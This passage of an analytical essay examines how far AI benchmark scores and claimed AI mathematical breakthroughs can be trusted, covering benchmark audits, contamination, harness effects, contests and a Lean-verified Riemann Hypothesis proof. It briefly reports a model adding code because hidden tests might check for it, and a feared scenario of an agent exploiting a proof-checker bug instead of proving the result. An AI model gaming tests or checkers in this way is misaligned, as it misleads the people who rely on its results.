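OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests for these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, classified 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.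 The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June.

Some of these flaws raise scores. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents put this figure at 4.1%. An audit of only a model's failures would miss such tasks.

The top score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro is itself suspicious. The engineers considered about 180 tasks, not counting those with lenient tests, broken in ways that should make a correct solution fail. If no solution could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 75%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 36 of them. The engineers may have been too strict, or the model may have guessed the required names from conventions elsewhere in the code or seen the original solutions in training.

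OpenAI has an interest in finding errors that lower its models' scores. But it also reported the lenient tests and published evidence that its own model had seen some of the answers, which makes the audits more credible.

### Regrading physics answers

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit of this kind by a team led by physicists and computer scientists at Yale, examined six physics benchmarks on which leading models had often scored poorly. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four of them, and the benchmarks' own graders rejected its answers to 250. Physics PhD students then worked out what had gone wrong in each case.

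| Benchmark | Answers rejected | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

HLE-Physics consists of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The other three benchmarks draw on textbooks, exams and olympiad-style problems. One PRISM-Physics question asks whether an electron took 33, 66 or 330 nanoseconds to reach a detector, but gives neither the distance nor the speed. On a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program compared their form and gave the model no credit.

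The count of 12 model errors is low for two reasons. A faulty question counted as the benchmark's error even if the model's answer was also bad, so the 12 include only errors on sound questions. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated assessment of each case, which may have influenced them.

Two people reviewed 196 of the cases and disagreed on 56, which a third person settled. In 34 of those, they disagreed over whether to blame the question or the grading. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, adding them to the 12 cases already blamed on it would give at most 34 of 250, barring mistakes in the undisputed verdicts. The conclusion that most of the rejections weren't the model's fault therefore looks safe, but the exact figure of 12 doesn't.

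The corrected scores warrant more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the 202 text-only questions in HLE-Physics and 78.7% on the 116 that Ansari and colleagues retained. They audited only questions that the model had failed and dropped 86 of them as faulty, which raises the score even if nothing else changes. The original 47.3% corresponds to about 96 correct answers, and 96 out of 116 is more than 82%.

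Repairing the 86 questions would have given a fairer result. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have scored about 45% on the full set if it had failed them all, and about 88% if it had solved them all. The true score may be closer to 88%, because Ansari and colleagues report that in many cases the model had solved the problem correctly and the key was wrong. But they didn't audit the 104 questions on which the grader accepted the model's answer, and some of those answers may match a wrong key.

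CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides stronger evidence. Specialists checked every question, found errors in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The two scores cover nearly the same questions, although a repair that states a missing assumption may also make a question slightly easier.

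CritPt, a set of 70 research-style challenges, is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, but Ansari and colleagues measured it at 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before they changed any of the wording. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set. The choice of questions therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the rest must come from the answer keys, the grading, or the tools and settings.

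The official CritPt answers aren't public, so each reviewer worked out a new key for the questions they took on. They could use AI tools if they verified the result themselves. If a reviewer relied too much on a model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol, those mistakes would be scored as correct. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 of the problem statements and, according to Ansari and colleagues, reported 88.4% for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on the corrected set. The agreement is reassuring, but it is only rough support because the model and judge were different.

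No group of physicists took the corrected tests, so these scores don't show that the models beat experts, but they do undermine the claim that low scores on these benchmarks prove that models lag far behind. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam likely to be wrong. If so, a specialist who answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would score about 70% on them, well short of the 90% that articles often give as the human level.

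### How evaluators detect contamination

Developers can search their training data for test questions, but outsiders rarely have access to that data and have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it included the questions. One method is to compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, as Brodeur and colleagues did with medical cases. This requires many questions from both periods, and the two sets have to be equally hard.

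Success on tasks that should be nearly impossible is another sign. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's reviewers had judged nearly impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this setting in about version 4.1, and added it because hidden tests might check for it.

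OpenAI then tested directly for memorisation. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original solution, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the solution in its questions, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

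All three models had been exposed to at least some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the solution, including the line numbers, when given little more than a problem's identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the real fix added.

A positive result of this kind is hard to explain without contamination. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a model may have gained from seeing a solution that it can't recite. The method also doesn't measure how many points contamination added to a score. OpenAI's claim that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen is plausible, but its published examples show recall rather than the size of the effect.

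Benchmark authors can help prevent contamination by placing a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers apply the filter and anyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

### Private and newly written questions

Keeping the questions private guards against accidental contamination more reliably. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems and tests models on the rest. But 42% of the original set had errors, and privacy may have delayed their discovery, since few outsiders could check the problems.

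Outsiders also have to trust whoever has access to the questions. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced o3, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The paper argues that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy evaluation, but presents no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch AI could look for signs of a breach by comparing the scores of OpenAI's models on the problems OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. A written agreement and prompt disclosure would have avoided much of the suspicion.

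Developers who know what kind of questions a test contains can train a model on close imitations, even if the test itself is fully secret. Branford and Kraft note that developers are thought to have done this for SWE-bench, with effects similar to memorisation. The resulting score would reflect real ability at that type of task but would be weaker evidence of programming ability in general.

New questions avoid contamination because they didn't exist when the model was trained. However, they can be used safely only once, and each new set may be easier or harder than the last, which makes progress hard to track. Harder questions are also more difficult to check, because fewer people can find a mistake in the answer key. *BYOB*, an essay on the decline of standard benchmarks, gives the example of First Proof, a set of ten research problems that 11 mathematicians took from their own unpublished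 work. Some are in fields with only dozens or hundreds of experts.

### The same model under different conditions

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its small reasoning model o3-mini had scored 32% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI ran the model on its high reasoning setting and got 11%. The gap changes the comparison with people, because 32% is just inside Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of 30 to 50% for the human baseline, while 11% is far below it.

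Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score. It suggested some combination of much more computation, tools, a more elaborate harness and voting among several answers, and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get the same performance. The reasoning OpenAI had shared from the high-scoring run was extremely long, and the model often caught its own errors and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. The 32% may well have been a fair measure of what OpenAI could get out of o3-mini, while the 11% was closer to what a user would see.

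Smaller changes in test conditions also affect scores. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times its usual token budget on FrontierMath, its score rose from 25% to 29%. In a separate set of runs, ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run. The answers to FrontierMath problems can't simply be looked up, but some problems depend on obscure results that a search might find.

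The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a study by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness, the software that runs the model on the test's tasks, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

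The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, and its score ranged from about 80% to under 40%. Some providers cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings. A test through the worst providers would put the model far below human experts, even though it outscores them when run through others.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

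The largest effect of a harness on a leading model in late 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

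ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
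| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a great deal with the Standard harness, where the model even did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, the model put more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness kept.

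Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

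ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between developers, and expects a future general AI to succeed under those conditions. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people. The Standard harness makes models discard their thoughts after each move, which in Firestone's terms is a limit the human players didn't have.

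The choice of harness may not affect whether GPT-6 Astra beats a typical person, though. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not experts. It says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below that with either harness and GPT-6 Astra scored above it with both, although Astra's scores come from a different set of games.

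News coverage often compared scores from the two harnesses as if they were equivalent. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW explains that many articles, including one of its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

### Can people still write tests that experts win?

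For years, the usual reasoning benchmark was a set of written questions that were easy to grade and that an expert could answer within a few hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* that this format is obsolete. Leading models now do so well on such questions that a test writer who wants experts to outscore them has to give up at least one of these features.

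The first option is to add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models got around 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

The second option is to use longer tasks. Epoch AI suggests playing a series of card games, in which a player should improve with experience, or writing a large piece of software such as a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer. The third is to accept answers that are hard to grade and rely on people who already judge such work. For example, an AI system could submit a paper to a conference or an article to a law review. Official judges had already graded AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by the same criteria as the students' work.

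The fourth option is to set tasks that no expert has done, such as open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can check, or optimisation tasks in which a better result is always possible. These tests can measure progress beyond human level, but they lack an expert baseline in the usual sense.

Epoch AI bases its argument on the saturation of well-known benchmarks and its own experience of writing them, so it can't rule out that somebody will find a new type of short written question that models can't answer. Models still make some odd mistakes. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. It finds such mistakes increasingly rare and doubts that they matter much in practice, because a model working on a larger task would often detect them.

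The audits mostly support Epoch AI's argument. On several benchmarks, models still seemed to struggle with short, well-defined problems, but much of this apparent weakness disappeared when experts corrected the questions and grading. The alternatives may not challenge models for long either. In May, Epoch AI suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game tests arguably belonged to its first category, and by September GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses.

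### What flawed benchmarks are still good for

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and thinks they have driven progress despite their flaws. The magazine cites ImageNet, where a neural network's clear win in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning even though its image labels contained many errors.

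*Benchmarking Culture*, a talk by another machine-learning researcher, helps explain how this can work. Researchers in the field convince one another by demonstration, and a shared dataset gives them a common task for showing that a new method is better. For that purpose, a benchmark mainly has to rank the methods correctly, so an error that lowers every model's score by the same few points does little harm.

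FrontierMath fits this view fairly well. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article on the update, reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. PHYBench is a counterexample. GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 points under the original grader, but the two were level at about 90% after Ansari and colleagues changed the grading and removed 13 faulty questions. The original grader evidently rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's way of writing formulas more often than Gemini's.

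Many errors in a benchmark can leave the ranking of models unchanged, because all the models take the same test with the same grader. These errors are more likely to distort a comparison with experts, since the human score often comes from an earlier version of the test (as on FrontierMath), a sample of its questions or a different grader.

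## Contests and unsolved problems

Contests provide human scores to compare with a model's. The organisers set the problems, mark the work and rank the contestants for reasons unrelated to AI, so a developer can't weaken the human baseline by recruiting bored experts or rushing them. The contestants have qualified through earlier rounds, many have trained for years, and they want to win. An unsolved problem is an even harder test, because to solve it a model has to do better than everyone who has tried.

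Contests and unsolved problems are both imperfect ways to compare models with human experts. Most contestants are students, and unsolved problems are by definition ones that people have failed to solve, which biases the comparison in the model's favor.

### What a rule change was worth at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI trained o1 further on programming to enter the 2024 informatics olympiad. Like the students, the resulting model had ten hours for six problems. OpenAI reports that the model wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and a selection procedure picked 50 to submit, the most the rules allowed. The procedure used the contest's public test cases, test cases the model wrote, and a learned scoring function.

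| Submissions per problem | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
| 50 | Selection procedure | 213 (49th percentile) |
| 10,000 | None | 362 (above the gold threshold) |

The selection procedure added 57 points. Raising the submission limit to 10,000 added another 149, even without any selection. The model could evidently write programs good enough for a gold medal but couldn't reliably distinguish them from its failures. With 10,000 submissions it didn't need to, because the official tests identified the programs that worked. The score of 362 is therefore similar to a pass@k score.

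The higher limit of 10,000 submissions per problem could be worth 149 points to the model but almost nothing to a student, even if it applied to both. Using the full limit on all six problems would mean submitting 60,000 programs in ten hours, or more than one every second.

OpenAI also tested the model in simulated Codeforces programming contests, with ten submissions allowed, and it did better than 93% of competitors. Much of the difference between the 49th and the 93rd percentile is probably due to who competes, since anyone can enter a Codeforces contest but a country sends at most four students to the olympiad.

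### The mathematics and programming contests of 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write full proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their models' results on both contests in 2025.

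| Contest | System | Result | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points | The olympiad's coordinators |
| IMO | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 of 42 points | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| ICPC | GPT-5 with an experimental OpenAI model | 12 of 12 problems | The contest's tests |
| ICPC | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | The contest's tests |

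Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the IMO, the threshold for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, while five students got full marks on all six. Google DeepMind's score is more reliable because the olympiad's own coordinators marked its proofs. They did not mark OpenAI's, but OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone with the expertise could check them.

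The proofs are sound, but only the companies' own statements support the claim that the models produced them under exam conditions. Both companies said that their models worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and OpenAI added that its model had no tools or internet access. Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, said that the organisers couldn't validate the methods, including how much computation the companies used and whether any person had helped.

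At the ICPC finals, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 and an experimental model both generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. They solved all 12 problems, 11 with a single submission each and the hardest with nine. A year earlier, OpenAI's olympiad model had needed thousands of submissions to reach gold, so the newer models were apparently much better at recognising a correct program. The human teams each had three students sharing one computer, while a company can run as many copies of a model as it is willing to pay for.

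These contests provide little evidence about professionals, because mathematicians and software engineers don't enter them. Many would probably lose to the medallists, who have practised more recently. A good researcher could do badly at the olympiad, which suggests that it leaves out much of what makes someone good at research.

Contests also lack the uncertainty that researchers face about the problem itself. A contestant knows that each question has a solution, that school mathematics is enough to reach it, and that it should take about an hour and a half. Knowing this rules out most approaches from the start. A researcher has no such assurance and may spend a year trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false.

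The format is also heavily practised. Students prepare with decades of past problems and worked solutions, which are also on the web for developers to use. A model can't recite the answers to new problems, but it may have seen hundreds of similar ones. The same is true of the students, so the contest between them is fair, although its problems don't represent mathematics in general.

### How hard had people tried?

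Unsolved problems have no answer key for a model to memorise, but a problem thought to be unsolved may have a forgotten solution that the model can find. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems. Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced in November 2025 that GPT-5 had helped to solve ten of them. The model had actually found existing solutions online that nobody had noticed.

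Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. This time the proof was new, and a proof checker had confirmed it. But Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that there were two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, explained that this version was easy because Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result, a connection experts had overlooked for years.

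When a problem has been "open for 30 years", generations of specialists may have failed to solve it, or hardly anyone may have tried. Verifying a solution with a proof checker doesn't show which is true. It would help to know who worked on the problem and for how long, but there is no such record for most of Erdős's problems.

Epoch AI's set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems makes it possible to calculate a success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a fixed budget for each problem, and reportedly solved five (7%) over all attempts. The 3% figure better predicts how the model would do on a similar problem with the same budget, because the 7% figure includes extra tries, much like the result under the relaxed limit at the informatics olympiad.

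A human score of zero is not a fair comparison for that 3%, because people score zero on any set of unsolved problems by definition. Suppose two groups of mathematicians, A and B, are equally able, and each would solve half of a set of 100 problems, independently of the other. A fails on 50, and B solves 25 of those, so B would win 25 to 0 on a test made only of A's failures. A would win by the same margin on a test made only of B's failures. A model can therefore solve problems that no one has solved without being better than people at mathematics overall.

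A fairer test would use problems that people have solved but not yet published. First Proof, the set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished work, comes close. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and shared its attempts, so its failures count as well as its successes. But only specialists can grade the attempts with any confidence.

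### Published successes and unreported failures

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection of results on long-standing open problems. An internal version of Astra had produced them for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a solution.

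A correct proof is still correct even if other attempts failed, so one success is enough to show that a model can solve a problem of this kind. Estimating how likely the model is to solve the next one, or how much a solution costs, requires data on every attempt.

If an announcement lists ten proofs but not the number of attempts, readers can't tell how much each proof cost. Suppose each attempt costs $2,000. If the model solves one problem in two, ten proofs take about 20 attempts and cost about $4,000 each. If it solves one in 50, they take about 500 attempts and cost about $100,000 each.

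A result from Meta looks different once the success rate is included. In 2024, news reports said that the company's AI had cracked a century-old problem about whether a changing system, such as a swinging pendulum, stays stable. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* reports that, on randomly generated problems, the model found the function that proves stability 10.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for earlier algorithms. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed on about nine in ten problems.

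The choice of problems matters as well as the number of attempts. OpenAI said its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People had therefore been making progress on those two problems, and the model seems to have completed work that others had begun. That is useful, but a smaller feat than solving a problem on which nobody had made progress for ten years.

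### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release was far larger and better documented. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public repository of results from an unreleased model. The repository holds 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

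The repository also gives the number of problems OpenAI posed to the model, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports as roughly 4,000. If each family of manuscripts stands for one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives 18%, but this counts some problems more than once.

Even the 9% figure is rough. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out minor successes. Some of the published proofs may be wrong, which would lower the rate. The figure also applies only to OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems, whose average difficulty is hard to judge.

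The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failures took as long, each family required about 32 hours (4,000 × 3 / 372). That is about ten times the advertised figure, but still very little computation for a research result, if the results hold up.

The manuscripts vary in reliability. Many include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain errors and has promised to post corrections as new versions. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he understood none of them. His check is helpful, but it can't establish that each formal statement matches the famous problem named in the manuscript's title.

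An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, put the number of open questions solved in the "hundreds" but has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation behind such results. OpenAI disclosed the computation and the number of problems, but not the model's name or the prompts. A prompt can contain a hint, so without the prompts outsiders cannot be sure how much the model did by itself.

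OpenAI says that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which leaves less room for help on individual problems. The exceptions include two of the most notable results, a proof of the Hodge conjecture (another of the great open problems) for a special class of geometric objects and a result about the Riemann zeta function. People also edited the write-up of the zeta function result for readability.

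The dispute over an earlier result shows why it is hard to determine what humans contributed. In September, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI had heard that rivals were close to a solution, and reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents. The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer using the approach that he and Alpöge were pursuing. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies this.

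Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, it knew the problem was within reach. People working on a famous problem usually don't know that, which is one of the main reasons they give up.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

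The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates the number of primes below x, and the positions of the zeros limit its error. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. In general, the error would grow only slightly faster than √x.

OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, a partial result that some call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which is much weaker than √x but far better than anything mathematicians could prove before. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument, which sets it apart from other recent AI proofs. In Hindustan Times' *AI has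 conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the proof combines many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

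Lean's check is reliable only if several other conditions hold. The first is that the code proves the intended statement. The mathematician James Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain of the proof on the first day, warned that code can prove the wrong one, in a news report reprinted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Here the statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.

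A proof could also rely on a hidden, unproved assumption. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, listed every axiom that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. Dozens of other people have compiled the code without errors.

The checking program itself could have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted all of Alpöge's proof in just over three minutes. Another checker, nanoda, written independently in a different programming language, also accepted it, in 28 minutes.

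Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six checkers he ran accepted the new version. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run their checks, but the verdicts come from conventional programs that anyone can rerun. An error in the proof now seems very unlikely.

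Mathematicians are much further behind in understanding the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the argument to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

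Some mathematicians consider this a serious fault. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. The complaint matters because the comparison with experts depends on whether a mathematician's job is to establish what is true or to explain why. Alpöge and Claude did the first better than anyone in 167 years, but they have barely started on the second.

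The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium Prize Problem, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved two days after the announcement, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt about the proof.

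### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Nearly everything known about the division of labour comes from a note by Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the note at length. The note's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement of its results on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A rival company's model therefore supplied part of the starting point.

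The new proof builds on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles an easier version of the hypothesis for objects called function fields. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity (roughly, how many times an expression vanishes at the same point), which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and then guided them to the right setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. In one of dozens of such steps, Claude proposed replacing multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, a construction from a different part of number theory. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain needed √X links.

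The mathematician Steven Strogatz concluded that Alpöge had played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That seems a fair reading of the note. It makes the proof a joint success for a specialist and a model, so we can't tell from it how either would have done alone. Mathematicians without Claude had failed since 1859, but it is unknown whether Claude could have succeeded with a less gifted number theorist directing it, or with none.

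In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, but had found a smaller new result about the zeros. At the time, the company didn't expect the methods to lead to a proof. Claude may have improved by November, but the later attempt also had OpenAI's results to build on and Alpöge's guidance.

Selection bias is less of a worry here than with the earlier announcements. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concedes that one could previously ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. This is a good point, since nobody can credibly say that Anthropic searched through thousands of obscure questions to find it. The success rate is still unknown, though, because Anthropic and its rivals haven't disclosed how many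 other great problems they have tried and failed to solve.

When Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there are still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, 2026). His objection does not challenge the mathematical achievement, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that the achievement extends to physical skills, which no proof can test.

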